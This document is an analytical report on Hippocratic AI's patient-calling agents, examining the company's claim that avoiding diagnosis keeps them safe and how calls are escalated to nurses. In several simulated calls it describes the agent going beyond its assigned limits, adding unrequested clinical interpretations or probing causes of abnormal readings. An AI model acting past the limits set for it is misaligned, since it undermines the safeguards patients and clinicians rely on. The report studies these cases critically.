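# Hippocratic AI's low-risk, non-diagnostic deployment as a safety approach

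## The company and its case for avoiding diagnosis

Hippocratic AI is a US company whose software phones patients and answers their calls on behalf of hospitals, insurers and drug companies. The software uses a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language. The company sells it as agents, which are language-model systems that each carry out a task, such as a check-in after a hospital stay, without a person directing every step. The agents do not diagnose or prescribe. The company calls their work "non-diagnostic", meaning that it does not identify illnesses or decide treatment, and "low-risk", meaning that an error should do little harm. These limits are a large part of the company's case that the agents are safe.

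Hippocratic AI began with a walk in December 2022, when Munjal Shah, now the chief executive, and Hemant Taneja, head of the venture-capital firm General Catalyst, discussed whether ChatGPT could help with the shortage of health workers. The company announced its plans in May 2023, with $50 million from General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz, as MedCity News' *Meet the Startup Promising to Deliver the 1st Healthcare-focused Generative AI Model* reported. Shah said then that the company aimed to close the staffing gap faster than anyone could train new people, and that the founders had avoided diagnostics with safety in mind. By October 2023, his previous company, a Medicare insurance brokerage called Health IQ, was in bankruptcy proceedings. MedCity News' interview with him that month, *Hippocratic AI CEO*, is the fullest early statement of his case.

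In March 2024, Hippocratic AI (2024) announced its first product, a "staffing marketplace" where hospitals and insurers could "hire" agents for chronic-care check-ins, follow-up after discharge, health surveys and calls before surgery. The company launched it for testing, and no agent could speak with patients unsupervised until 5,000 nurses, 500 physicians and the company's more than 40 partners had completed a third round of safety tests.

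Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI lands $126M series C to expand patient-facing AI agents* reported that by November 2025 the company had clients in six countries, including Cleveland Clinic, Northwestern Medicine and Ochsner Health. That month's investment round valued it at $3.5 billion, and in a 2026 Amazon Web Services listing it claimed more than 60 customers. Hippocratic AI's count of use rose from 115 million "clinical patient interactions" in November 2025 to 150 million in January 2026. *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the newest model was trained on more than 323 million "patient conversations". These are all company figures, and the unit changes, so they are better evidence of growth than of how many patients have talked with an agent.

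The calls run on Polaris, a system in which one primary model talks to the patient and specialist models check and advise it. The 2024 version had just over a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The November 2026 version has 7.4 trillion parameters and 30 specialist models.

### A heart-failure check-in

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), the company's technical paper, includes a simplified script for calling someone with congestive heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body.

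The agent asks to speak with the patient, then asks for a full name and either a date of birth or a medical-record number. At this point the primary model has none of the patient's health information. It forwards the answers to a separate component, which checks them against a protected database. The call ends after a few failed attempts. The system adds the patient's medications and lab results to the primary model's input only after a match, so a stranger who answers the phone cannot get the model to reveal a record it doesn't yet have.

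The agent then works through a long list. It goes over each medication and dose, and the patient's diet, with advice on salt and fluids where necessary. It asks about shortness of breath, chest pain, a dry cough, swelling in the feet, legs or stomach, and whether the patient has started using more pillows at night. It also asks about weight, because a gain of more than 2 pounds in a day or 5 in a week can mean fluid is building up. The order is loose and patients wander off the subject, so a specialist model tracks which items remain. Calls often run past 20 minutes.

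Other specialist models compare the patient's answers with the record or decide whether to pass them on to a human. In one simulated call in the paper, a patient with diabetes reported a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blamed the previous night's miso soup. One specialist model flagged the reading as high. Another instructed the primary model to tell the patient that it had noted the problem and would let the care team know.

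Near the end of the heart-failure script, the agent tells the patient that they have just done a simple assessment together, encourages the patient to repeat it at home every day, and offers some exercise coaching. The script itself uses the word "assessment", which is fairly close to the diagnosis that the company rules out.

### Six premises

Shah and his colleagues have made their safety case in pieces, across interviews and papers. Put together, it runs as follows.

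1. Staff shortages harm patients. Mukherjee and colleagues start from a forecast that the US will be short of more than 4 million health workers by 2026.
2. Much of the care that patients miss is conversation that requires no diagnosis. The same paper gives examples: asking whether patients take their medicine, whether they are following instructions before and after a procedure, and how they are generally.
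3. Errors in such conversation do less harm. Shah told MedCity News that the company would not let anyone even try to use its models for diagnosis, because "I don't think it's safe, honestly", and that it was concentrating on "low risk activities".
4. Testers can examine a narrow task thoroughly. "We can't test a broad thing," Shah said in the same interview. He wanted separate products for colonoscopy preparation, knee replacement and heart failure, and no general-purpose model for other firms to adapt.
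5. A human catches what remains. Mukherjee and colleagues list, as part of the safety design, guardrails that "bring in a human supervisor when necessary".
6. Success on low-risk tasks earns trust in the technology. This comes from *Munjal Shah*, a promotional article that HealthManagement.org ran in December 2023, which presents low-risk uses as Shah's way of getting sceptical patients and providers to engage with language models at all.

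The safety argument depends partly on the claims about staffing and missed care, because they determine what an agent's call should be compared with. If nobody would otherwise phone the patient, a call that is nearly always right is probably better than no call, but if a nurse would have phoned, the agent has to be about as good as the nurse. Much of the disagreement between the company and its critics is about which of these is the case in hospitals.

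It is also unclear whether the company avoids diagnosis on principle or only for now. Forbes reported in 2023 that the bots would not diagnose, "at least not yet". Shah's own reason is that diagnosis by language model isn't safe, a judgement that could change as the technology does. At the launch, MedCity News described models that might fill in for endocrinologists, physicians whose job includes diagnosis, and mentioned eventual reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices. The idea of earning trust on easy tasks also suggests that harder tasks will follow.

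The company's rule against diagnosis has held for more than three years. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* currently says that the company's agents "never diagnose conditions or prescribe medications". But the same page says the company decides what to build based on whether "generative AI can operate safely" in an area, and the answer will shift as models improve. So the ban looks like a firm product rule with a conditional reason behind it, and the range of tasks allowed under the rule has already widened.

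### The shortage and the missing calls

The company's shortage figures don't agree well. Besides the forecast of 4 million, Shah told Bloomberg that there were "three million missing healthcare workers", a remark that Digital Health Insights repeated, and told MedCity News that the country has 3 million nurses and needs another 900,000. The Polaris paper also cites a government estimate of more than 200,000 nursing positions to fill every year until 2031. That estimate includes openings left by retiring nurses, which are common in any large occupation. The paper's more useful figure is that 16.7% of hospitals, or about one in six, expected a critical staffing shortage in 2023. That is a serious problem for those hospitals, but less than the general collapse that the larger figures suggest.

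Some critics deny that there is a nursing shortage. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, used the heading "There's No Shortage of Nurses" and pointed out that healthcare leads US job growth. Job growth alone doesn't refute a shortage, since demand may be growing faster. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Hospital as a Site of Struggle* reports that roughly 5.6 million people in the US hold a registered nurse's licence, which is more awkward for the company. If Shah's count of 3 million nurses is about right, the licensed nurses not included in it far outnumber the 900,000 he wants to add. Many of them will have retired or moved to other work, and some would never come back, but the comparison suggests that part of the problem is keeping nurses.

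When Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) explained its investment in Hippocratic AI, it cited clinician burnout and a study which found that the average hospital had turned over 100.5% of its workforce in five years. If nurses leave because of burnout, some might stay if agents took over their phone calls. But agents that let a hospital run with fewer nurses could drive more of them away, and the premise of a shortage is compatible with either outcome.

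None of these figures measures harm to patients, either. The company relies on individual cases to show that harm, and Shah's most personal one is about his mother. She told her family she was healthy but left her blood-pressure prescription unfilled for five years, and by the time she received care she had a blood pressure of 220 and early heart failure. Shah said the pharmacy data showed the problem and "somebody could have called". *Healthcare's Age of Abundance*, a paper that carries the names of both Becker's Healthcare and Hippocratic AI, covers the 2026 company summit where he told the story.

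The evidence that such calls go unmade is better than the evidence on shortages. At one health system in the paper, 1,700 patients were overdue for a lung scan and had not responded to texts and letters. An agent phoned them and re-engaged 249, about 15%, one of whom had cancer and began treatment. Cincinnati Children's had been completing fewer than 2% of its health-risk calls to Spanish-speaking families, and with an agent it completed more than 40%. The agent did not have to diagnose anyone in either case. However, the source is not neutral, and neither case has a comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 249 patients a human caller with enough time would have reached.

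Some support for Shah's account comes from outside the company. *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*, a 2025 Euronews report written with the Associated Press, describes an Arkansas hospital whose staff must make hundreds of calls a week to prepare patients for surgery. Many of those patients only answer in the evening. The hospital bought an assistant from a different firm, Qventus, but the unmet need is the kind Shah describes.

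A good deal of useful conversation isn't happening, and some of it plainly needs no diagnosis, but the evidence doesn't show that this is "much of the unmet need." The critic Dinsmore, in *No Bots Please*, points out that licensed practical nurses, who work under a physician's direction, spend most of their time on physical tasks such as dressing wounds, starting intravenous lines and removing catheters. Phone agents can't do these tasks, so only part of the nursing shortage is a shortage of conversation. Roschelle Fritz, a nursing researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Euronews that the very sick account for the bulk of US health care and that it is uncertain whether chatbots suit them.

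Not every new call responds to a medical need. Another agent in the Becker's paper persuaded 464 patients to bring their specialty prescriptions back to the hospital's pharmacy, which recovered $1.5 million in recurring margin.

Shah himself distinguishes "autopilot," in which an agent takes over calls that staff already make, from "infinite pilot," in which it makes calls that nobody would have made. The lung-scan calls are mostly infinite pilot. Advocate Health, a large non-profit system, used an agent as autopilot. The agent got through a year's worth of cold calling in a month, and a vice president said that the nurses who used to make those calls could now spend the time on patients. The fair comparison for an autopilot agent is a nurse on the phone. The company started with autopilot, so the argument that any call beats no call applies least to its early products.

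### Support or replacement

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, thinks AI in healthcare is meant to replace nurses. Its representative Michelle Mahon told Euronews that "the entire ecosystem is designed to automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers." The union has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals, demanding a say in how hospitals use AI and protection for nurses who overrule automated advice. Wells (2026), in *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, made the charge against Hippocratic AI specifically, calling it a firm "riding on the premise that AI can effectively replace nurses".

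In March 2024 Gizmodo found a page on the company's website that compared an agent's $9 an hour with a human nurse's $90. The comparison exaggerated the agent's price advantage. Popular Science's *Silicon Valley wants to deploy AI nursebots to handle your care* noted that registered nurses earned an average of $38.74 an hour in 2022. By the time of the Euronews report, the company had dropped the $9 line and was stressing its safety testing. It declined to be interviewed. The company still advertises lower prices, and the headline of its November announcement of its newest model ends with "With Lower Pricing" (Hippocratic AI, 2026).

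Shah answered, in a company press release that Healthcare Dive (2024) carried, that the agents are for "augmenting the human workforce, not replacing it", and that they free nurses for work that needs more skill. Hippocratic AI now promises to "support — and never replace" clinical teams, and some customers back this up. But the company can't really guarantee it, because hospitals decide what to do with the hours an agent saves. Having once advertised its agents by the hourly wage, the company knows that some buyers will use those hours to cut staff. Staffing levels at customer hospitals before and after they bring in agents would be better evidence than either side's account of the motives.

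In October 2023, Shah described the plan to MedCity News as building "an actual nurse". When the shortage of 900,000 nurses came up, he replied, "Great. I'll give you the 900,000." But by November 2026 he was refusing to call an agent a nurse, according to the episode notes for *Hippocratic AI’s Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, from NEJM AI Grand Rounds, a podcast by the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine. In the same episode, he discussed a hospice-related use in which the technology did not provide the emotional support that families needed.

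The new wording has some value for safety, because a patient who believes a nurse is on the line may assume that someone with a licence has weighed the symptoms, and may not ask anyone else. The wording has less effect on the work Polaris does. In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues defined that work as tasks "typically performed by nurses, medical assistants, social workers, and nutritionists". Follow-up after a hospital stay, one of the first jobs the company advertised, is still among the first that new customers buy.

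## Which tasks count as non-diagnostic and low-risk

Hippocratic AI treats a follow-up call after a hospital stay as both non-diagnostic and low-risk. Mukherjee and colleagues combined the two terms in 2024, when they gave Polaris the objective of performing "low risk non-diagnostic tasks". But "non-diagnostic" describes the kind of judgement an agent makes, while "low-risk" describes how much harm its mistakes could do, and a task can have either property without the other. Telling someone with a runny nose that it's probably a cold is a diagnosis, though a mistake usually does little harm. An agent that reads an insulin dose aloud from a chart isn't diagnosing anything, but it could kill the patient by getting a digit wrong.

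Whether a task is non-diagnostic also depends on what counts as a diagnosis. The 2024 paper contrasts Polaris with AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations, and limits Polaris to talk that is "neither diagnostic, nor directed to clinical decision making". Diagnosing can mean only naming an illness that the patient doesn't yet know about, or it can mean any inference from a symptom or measurement to what is happening in the body, including that a known illness is getting worse. The company's agents fit its non-diagnostic rule much better under the narrower definition.

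The company's main tasks sort roughly as follows.

| Task | Judgement the agent makes | What a serious error could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Almost none | A missed visit, which matters most if it was for a scan or cancer treatment |
| Instructions before a procedure | Little, if a clinician has already set them | A cancelled procedure, or bleeding or a clot if the error concerns medicines |
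| Medication review | Compares what the patient takes with the record, and advises | An overdose, a missed treatment or a harmful combination |
| Lab results | Places a number within a range, and sometimes explains it | False reassurance or needless alarm |
| Symptom questions after discharge | Decides whether a complaint points to trouble | Late treatment of a worsening illness, possibly death |

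A task that needs less judgement can carry more risk. For example, instructions before a procedure need less judgement than lab results, but a mistake in them can do more damage.

### Borderline cases

In one of the paper's examples, a patient asked whether a TSH level of 5.5 was normal. TSH stimulates the thyroid and rises when the gland produces too little hormone. A specialist model supplied the normal range, 0.4 to 5, and instructed the primary model to mention that levothyroxine, which the patient was taking, can lower TSH. The primary model did so, but added that the result "might indicate that your thyroid isn't producing enough hormones" and then suggested that the patient talk to their doctor.

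This is a hedged diagnosis in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone and someone who takes it almost certainly knows about the problem. A mistake would probably do little harm, since doctors adjust thyroid doses over weeks and the agent sent the patient back to a doctor. The sentence's content is less worrying than the fact that the primary model added an interpretation when nothing in the specialist model's message called for one.

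In another such case, a patient with diabetes reported a fasting blood sugar of 138, and the agent suggested diet, stress and the timing of medication as possible reasons. It then said, "Let's work together to figure out what might be causing this." Looking for the cause of an abnormal reading is a large part of diagnosis.

The Advil example is about treatment. A patient with high blood pressure mentioned taking Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, for headaches. Polaris answered that drugs of this type can raise blood pressure and that "it's best to steer clear of it". In the company's design, physicians make this decision in advance by approving tables of over-the-counter medicines to avoid with each condition, and a specialist model checks the patient's medicines against them.

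A similar test case suggests that the task takes more judgement than a lookup. A patient with heart failure and high blood pressure had started taking Zyrtec-D, an allergy medicine that contains a decongestant. Polaris advised against it. GPT-4, the general-purpose OpenAI model used for comparison, called the drug generally safe and recommended monitoring the patient's blood pressure more closely. The reviewers marked both answers correct. Stopping a drug and continuing it under observation are different treatment plans, so the reviewers seem to have given credit for mentioning blood pressure without grading the advice itself.

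If an agent wrongly warns someone off Advil (ibuprofen), they have a headache for longer or take something else, but wrongly approving it for someone with chronic kidney disease could cause lasting kidney damage. The headaches also deserve attention because they can accompany very high blood pressure. Polaris asked whether the patient was taking Advil for "any specific discomfort or pain", although the patient had just said why.

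Medication review can be even more dangerous. Another simulated patient wasn't always sure they had taken their morning dose of digoxin, a heart drug, and might take a second "just to be safe". A poisonous dose of digoxin is not much larger than a useful one. The agent correctly repeated the prescribed dose and asked how many tablets the patient was taking, but it warned only of "certain side effects". The task required no diagnosis, but it's hard to call it low-risk.

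The example closest to diagnosis illustrates the reasoning the researchers train for and isn't taken from a call. When a patient remarks that "my shoes do not fit", the agent should infer, as a nurse would, that the patient's ankles are swollen, the body is retaining fluid, and the patient's heart failure is getting worse. The patient already has a diagnosis of heart failure, so the agent names no new disease. But a stricter ban on diagnosis would make such a call more dangerous, because an agent that ignored the remark would leave a deteriorating patient at home. Missing the sign could lead to a hospital admission or death, while a false alarm mostly takes up a nurse's time.

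A colonoscopy check-in, one of the paper's three main uses, can lead to serious harm even when it requires no medical judgement. Mukherjee and colleagues don't discuss blood thinners, but some colonoscopy patients take them. The doctor decides whether and when the patient should stop taking them, and the agent only has to repeat the instruction. If the patient stops too late, removing a polyp can cause serious bleeding. If the patient stops too early, or stops when the doctor wanted them to continue, a clot could cause a stroke.

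*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent reasoning errors start with faulty input, such as a misheard medication or a swapped digit in a vital sign. Avoiding diagnosis does little to prevent these input errors.

Shah told NEJM AI Grand Rounds about a hospice use in which families went without the emotional support they needed, a harm that neither label covers. The episode notes mention no medical mistake. In the company's 2024 tests, clinicians graded medical advice on a scale from "nothing incorrect" to death, so a call that left a grieving family feeling worse could get the best grade. The same survey asked separately whether the AI listened and cared, but nurses and physicians playing patients answered those questions, and hospice families might answer differently. Shah deserves credit for telling the story,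 which suggests that some calls don't suit an agent even if everything it says is accurate.

### The same task with sicker patients

Euronews reported that nursing experts who study AI think patient-facing programmes may work for people who are relatively healthy and proactive about their care. Roschelle Fritz objected that the heaviest users of care are very sick. A task therefore can't be called low-risk without knowing who the patient is. A question about over-the-counter medicines is nearly harmless for a healthy 30-year-old, but a wrong answer could put a 75-year-old with heart failure, failing kidneys and nine prescriptions in hospital. Two of the three main uses in the 2024 paper, follow-up for heart failure and care for chronic kidney disease, involve patients more like the 75-year-old.

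A nurse's story in the Euronews report shows how an instruction that suits most patients can endanger one. A computer system at a Nevada hospital flagged a new arrival for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, found that the patient was on dialysis, so that dose could be dangerous. A supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, but a physician stepped in. The software was not a phone agent, but Hart could examine the patient, which no phone agent can do.

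Polaris's specialist models adjust its advice to the patient's conditions and prescriptions, which is much better than reading everyone the same script. The quality of that advice still depends on a complete record and an accurate description from the patient. Sick patients may also gain the most from a call that nobody else would make. Fritz's objection is therefore a stronger argument against the label "low-risk" than against phoning these patients.

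### Expected harm

A service can be low-risk on each call and still do a lot of harm in total. Its expected harm is:

**calls × error rate × share of errors uncaught × average severity**

The number of calls matters even when errors are rare, as some invented figures show. Suppose that agents make 10 million non-diagnostic calls and err in 0.01% of them, while another AI system makes 1,000 diagnoses and errs in 5%. The calls produce 1,000 errors and the diagnoses produce 50. Each call is 500 times less likely to contain an error than each diagnosis, but the calls produce 20 times as many errors. If people catch the same share of both, the diagnostic errors would have to be 20 times as severe on average to do equal harm.

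Diagnostic errors may well be that severe, but the share that people catch probably differs too. A physician can reject a diagnosis that an AI system suggests, while a patient at home often has nobody to check what an agent said. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people miss 80% of the errors on calls and 20% of the errors in diagnosis. Then 800 call errors and 10 diagnostic errors get through, and the diagnostic errors have to be 80 times as severe to do the same total harm.

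The calls may still be worth making, since ten million useful calls could do far more good than 1,000 diagnoses. A patient deciding whether to answer should also care about the risk of one call rather than the total. Avoiding diagnosis should make errors less severe, and perhaps lower the error rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls, which the low price of an agent pushes up. Average severity also doesn't show how uneven the harm is, since a thousand wrong answers about parking matter less than one wrong instruction about a blood thinner.

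### Legal status

US law uses a different test from the company's. Broadly, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, so a product can avoid diagnosis and still be a device. Congress made several exceptions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials, describes them. One exception covers administrative support for a health facility, and an agent that only books appointments probably qualifies.

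Another exception covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with medical decisions. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

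An agent advising a patient by phone fails the third condition, so the exception doesn't cover it. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and planned exercise. They class it as a device because it is not intended for a professional and it supports an urgent decision.

Another of their examples partly resembles the heart-failure check-in. Software that analyses information such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict a hospital admission for heart failure is a device even when professionals use it. Both this software and Polaris try to catch worsening heart failure early, though Polaris asks about weight and swelling and doesn't predict admissions.

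A maker whose software falls outside the exception doesn't necessarily have to seek FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital-health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* describes one of these policies, under which the agency doesn't expect makers to submit certain minimal-risk software for review. This includes software that helps patients manage a condition "without providing specific treatment suggestions". The FDA's examples include reminders and motivational guidance for smokers trying to quit. Many of the company's calls would fit this description, but advising a patient with high blood pressure to avoid Advil would be harder to fit because it looks like a specific treatment suggestion.

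Hippocratic AI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it considers any of its agents a medical device. It says they "do not diagnose or prescribe", but that doesn't settle whether they are medical devices. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, discussing ChatGPT Health, says a maker's account of its own intentions isn't enough to escape regulation. OpenAI also markets that chatbot as non-diagnostic.

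The company has not always kept to its own limits in its publicity. A press release from Hippocratic AI (2025) about a federal health-technology programme quoted Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, describing the company's tools as helping people with "checking symptoms, understanding treatment options, or navigating care more easily". The company also pledged that its tools would "clearly distinguish educational content from clinical guidance", which suggests that it expected them to handle both.

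McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical-device software to use patient-facing language models. If that description is right, no Hippocratic AI agent had received such clearance before then.

### How the scope widened

The first system was already broader than Shah's 2023 plan, which called for a separate product for each procedure or condition. Mukherjee and colleagues wanted the system to "answer any question the patients may have" and to handle tangents, so a call about colonoscopy preparation could turn into a conversation about chest pain.

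By April 2026 the system could also book appointments, transfer calls and send text messages, according to the company's paper from that month. It checked the scheduling system to confirm that a booking went through. Booking involves little medical judgement and is easy to verify, so adding it probably lowered the average risk of a call.

The AI Front Door is a bigger departure. On the page for its paper with Becker's Healthcare, the company promises "one natural conversation that handles any question", from billing to clinical matters, drawing on the patient's full medical history. This is hard to reconcile with Shah's view that a broad product can't be tested. The company knows roughly what will come up when an agent phones a patient about a colonoscopy, but someone who phones a hospital could be calling about anything, including an emergency.

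Nurse Copilot brought the agents into hospitals, where clinicians start them for inpatients. Cleveland Clinic, OhioHealth and Cincinnati Children's helped design these agents, which the company claims save nurses one to four hours per shift. Hospital patients are sicker than most people at home, which makes errors more serious, but nurses are nearby and may catch more errors. In July, *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* (Pennic, 2026) reported that WellSpan, a Pennsylvania health system, was expanding its use of the company's agents in inpatient and outpatient care.

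In August, Hippocratic AI (2026) announced "orchestrators", which it described as "focused on outcomes, not tasks". The original safety argument relied on picking safe tasks in advance. A system pursuing an outcome, such as keeping heart-failure patients out of hospital, may have to choose its own tasks, and deciding which patient most urgently needs a call is a clinical judgement. The newest version of Polaris makes smaller judgements of this kind during a call. It logs its planning decisions, and Pennic reported that medical directors can check the log for risks the model "flagged or deferred".

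Hippocratic AI has kept to its ban on diagnosis better than to its restriction to low-risk tasks. The company still rules out diagnosing and prescribing, and the agents in its published examples mostly comply in the narrow sense that they don't name a new illness. The restriction to low-risk tasks has loosened a good deal. When an agent takes any question, or talks with patients in hospital beds, the choice of task no longer keeps the risk low, and safety depends much more on whether someone catches the agent's mistakes.

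## How a call is passed to a human

When a call goes beyond what an agent should handle, Hippocratic AI relies on a human nurse to take over. The company tells buyers that "every agent knows when to bring in a human" and that the handover happens during the call. It also counts as escalation a slower process in which the system flags a call and a human reviews it within 24 hours.

If an agent fails to escalate a call when it should, a patient who needs a human is left with only the agent. Escalating calls unnecessarily takes up nurses' time, and if it happens too often, it can make them slower to respond when a patient does need them. Euronews reported that nurses already get many false alarms from hospital AI, which sometimes flags a bowel movement as an emergency.

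In the kind of example Hippocratic AI favours, an agent phoned a 65-year-old woman who said that her chest hurt and she could barely breathe. The agent asked some questions and transferred her to a nurse, and a hospital admitted her. The company called it "possibly the first life saved by an AI agent intervention". Nobody else was on the phone with her, but almost anyone would have recognised the emergency, so vaguer complaints are a harder test of the system.

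### The three escalation models

In the 2024 version of Polaris, as Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, three models handle escalation in sequence:

1. A symptom detector checks everything the patient says, while the primary model carries on the conversation. It looks for any symptom that might need a human.
2. If it finds one, the system adds a fixed set of follow-up questions to the primary model's instructions. The primary model asks them, and a state model tracks whether the patient has given all the necessary information.
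3. An evaluator then decides whether the patient needs a human. If so, the system transfers the call, and if not, the primary model goes back to its checklist.

In the paper's example, one patient has a problem at work that is "a pain in the neck", and another is at work and says "my neck really hurts". A search for the words "neck" and "pain" would flag the first patient, who is only annoyed, and miss the second, whom the detector should flag. Whether the second patient is then passed to a nurse depends on the answers to follow-up questions, because a sore neck is usually a strained muscle, but a stiff neck with a fever can mean meningitis.

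To train the three models, the company had nurses play patients and work a particular symptom into the conversation in various ways. The nurses then marked where the symptom came up, when the agent had learned enough to decide, and whether the call needed a human. The company retrained the models on these labels, collected more conversations with the improved versions, and repeated the process.

### An ibuprofen overdose

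The specialist models for medicines and lab values can also start an escalation. In one of the paper's examples, a patient said they had been taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. One model picks out the name of the drug, and another compares the dose with a limit. The patient's total was 4,800 mg a day, above the limit of 3,200 mg, so the medication specialist sent the primary model a warning that the dose could be harmful and an instruction to call the escalation specialist. The agent warned the patient, offered to connect them with a nurse and asked them to hold.

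This escalation is mechanical, since the system only had to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a limit, but someone had to choose that limit. The usual daily maximum for prescribed ibuprofen is 3,200 mg, while the limit on US over-the-counter packets is 1,200 mg unless a doctor says otherwise. Someone taking 2,400 mg without consulting a doctor would be at double the packet's limit but still below the threshold in this example.

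The system checks lab values and vital signs similarly. For systolic blood pressure, the upper number, it treats 90 to 120 as normal and 60 to 250 as plausible. If a patient reports 500, the agent asks whether they made a mistake. A reading of 190 is plausible but dangerous, so the escalation models determine whether to transfer the call. The reading of 140 over 90 that the patient blamed on miso soup led only to a note to the care team.

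The rules seem less consistent for prescriptions. Mukherjee and colleagues write that the medication specialist involves the care team when a patient departs from a prescribed dose, and they cite the digoxin call as an example, but the published extract shows no handover. A patient who may be taking double doses of digoxin arguably needs a nurse as much as the one taking too much ibuprofen.

In the company's 2024 tests, Polaris dealt correctly with 82% of over-the-counter overdose cases, compared with 58% for human nurses. The other 18% might never reach the escalation models. The tests included no separate score for those models.

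In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the specialist models for lab values, medicines and escalation now worked together on follow-up questions. Some models run more slowly in the background and can pause the system for a check before a sensitive action. Software also checks each transfer before and after it happens.

### Deciding that nobody is needed

Hippocratic AI's agents may not diagnose, but the safeguard of passing calls to a human depends on a skill close to diagnosis. Deciding that a symptom can wait is a clinical judgement, which nurses on advice lines call triage. The company uses similar language. *Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough*, by its chief product officer (Parikh, 2026), describes one group of models handing over to another to "triage severity". Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* says that the final escalation model "determines clinical severity", and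 the company's *Polaris 5.0* advertises that "we schedule with clinical judgment".

Triage is a different skill from diagnosis because it only requires judging how soon someone should look at the patient, not picking the right cause from many. An agent can transfer a patient with chest pain to a human without knowing whether it's a heart attack or heartburn. It can also err on the side of caution, since a needless transfer does comparatively little harm.

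When the evaluator decides against a transfer, it has in effect judged that the chest pain is probably not urgent. The patient hears the agent move on to the next question and may take that as reassurance. The company could avoid this judgement by transferring every patient who mentions a symptom, but then the agents would save nurses much less time.

The company's best reply is that its agents follow set protocols based on nursing guidelines. Emergency dispatchers, many of whom have no clinical licence, sort calls with scripted questions, so a good script can replace a lot of expertise. But the agent still has to notice when a script applies. Parikh describes a patient who asked for a neurology appointment because lightning had just struck them. An agent could have booked the appointment correctly and still failed the patient by missing the emergency. Parikh says the company assigns specialist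 models to catch such cases and that never missing one is "non-negotiable", but doesn't say what happened on that call.

The three escalation models form a chain, so they don't provide much redundancy among themselves. This weakens another reply, that the system has redundant checks. If the detector misses a symptom, the follow-up questions never start and the evaluator has nothing to evaluate. Parikh calculates that with 98% accuracy at each of ten steps in such a chain, a call goes right less than 82% of the time.

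Real redundancy needs a separate model that can catch what the detector missed. Parikh says the company found that a general checker, asked whether the system had made a mistake, "has the same error rate" as the system because it faces the same problem. A checker helps only if it answers a narrower question or has more time to answer. The ibuprofen check is narrow enough, but whether a person needs a nurse is a much harder question to narrow down. A slower model can review the whole call afterwards, which may be soon enough for a wound that is getting infected but not for a stroke. Checks on the transfer can't catch missed escalations, because no transfer takes place.

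The models also depend on the same speech recognition, so one misheard word can mislead all of them. Pennic reported that the newest version cut misheard medications or symptoms from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls, in a sample of 2,778 calls that clinicians reviewed. That leaves about one mistake in every 500 calls, and many of these are probably harmless.

The third reply is that nurses labelled the training data. The labels should bring the models closer to a nurse's judgement, but a nurse playing a patient has instructions to mention a symptom, while real patients often leave symptoms out or play them down. The company has since built a more demanding test from 3,400 transcripts of patient calls. Three nurses labelled each transcript, and a senior clinician settled the cases where they disagreed too much. Polaris 5 got 99.75% right, with eight or nine mistakes. The company reports 95.56% for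 Polaris 4, but it appears to have tested that version without the specialist models, so the improvement between versions may be smaller than the difference in scores.

This is the strongest evidence that the models can triage. It also confirms that triage takes judgement, because it relied on three nurses and an adjudicator, who would not be needed to compare two numbers such as 4,800 and 3,200. The company's replies work well for doses, lab values and obvious emergencies. They are weaker for a patient who mentions something serious only in passing, or not at all.

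### What a phone agent can't notice

Michelle Collins, dean of the nursing college at Loyola University, told Euronews that even the most sophisticated technology will miss signs that nurses routinely pick up, such as facial expressions and odours. She was talking about AI in nursing generally, and added that people aren't perfect either and that it would be "foolish" to reject the technology completely.

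A nurse on the phone can't see a grey face or smell an infected wound either. Collins's point is therefore a weak objection to an agent that takes over a nurse's phone calls, and a stronger one to an agent that replaces a visit or a bedside conversation.

A nurse on the phone can hear that someone is short of breath or confused. The 2024 version of Polaris turned speech into text before its language models processed it, and Mukherjee and colleagues listed pitch, rhythm and emotional tone among the signals they weren't yet using. The company has since narrowed this gap. The 2026 paper describes a system that responds to hesitation and signs of distress, mainly by adjusting its tone, and Polaris 5 can tell a wet cough from a dry one. It is unclear how much these changes have improved escalation.

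### What the escalation rates show

The company's escalation rates fell sharply in the summer of 2025, when it moved from Polaris 3 to Polaris 4. Mukherjee and colleagues give these figures:

| Measure | Polaris 3 (June 2025) | Polaris 4 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| All escalations | 3.40% | 0.77% |
| Immediate transfers | 1.22% | 0.26% |
| Escalation errors | 0.32% | 0.07% |

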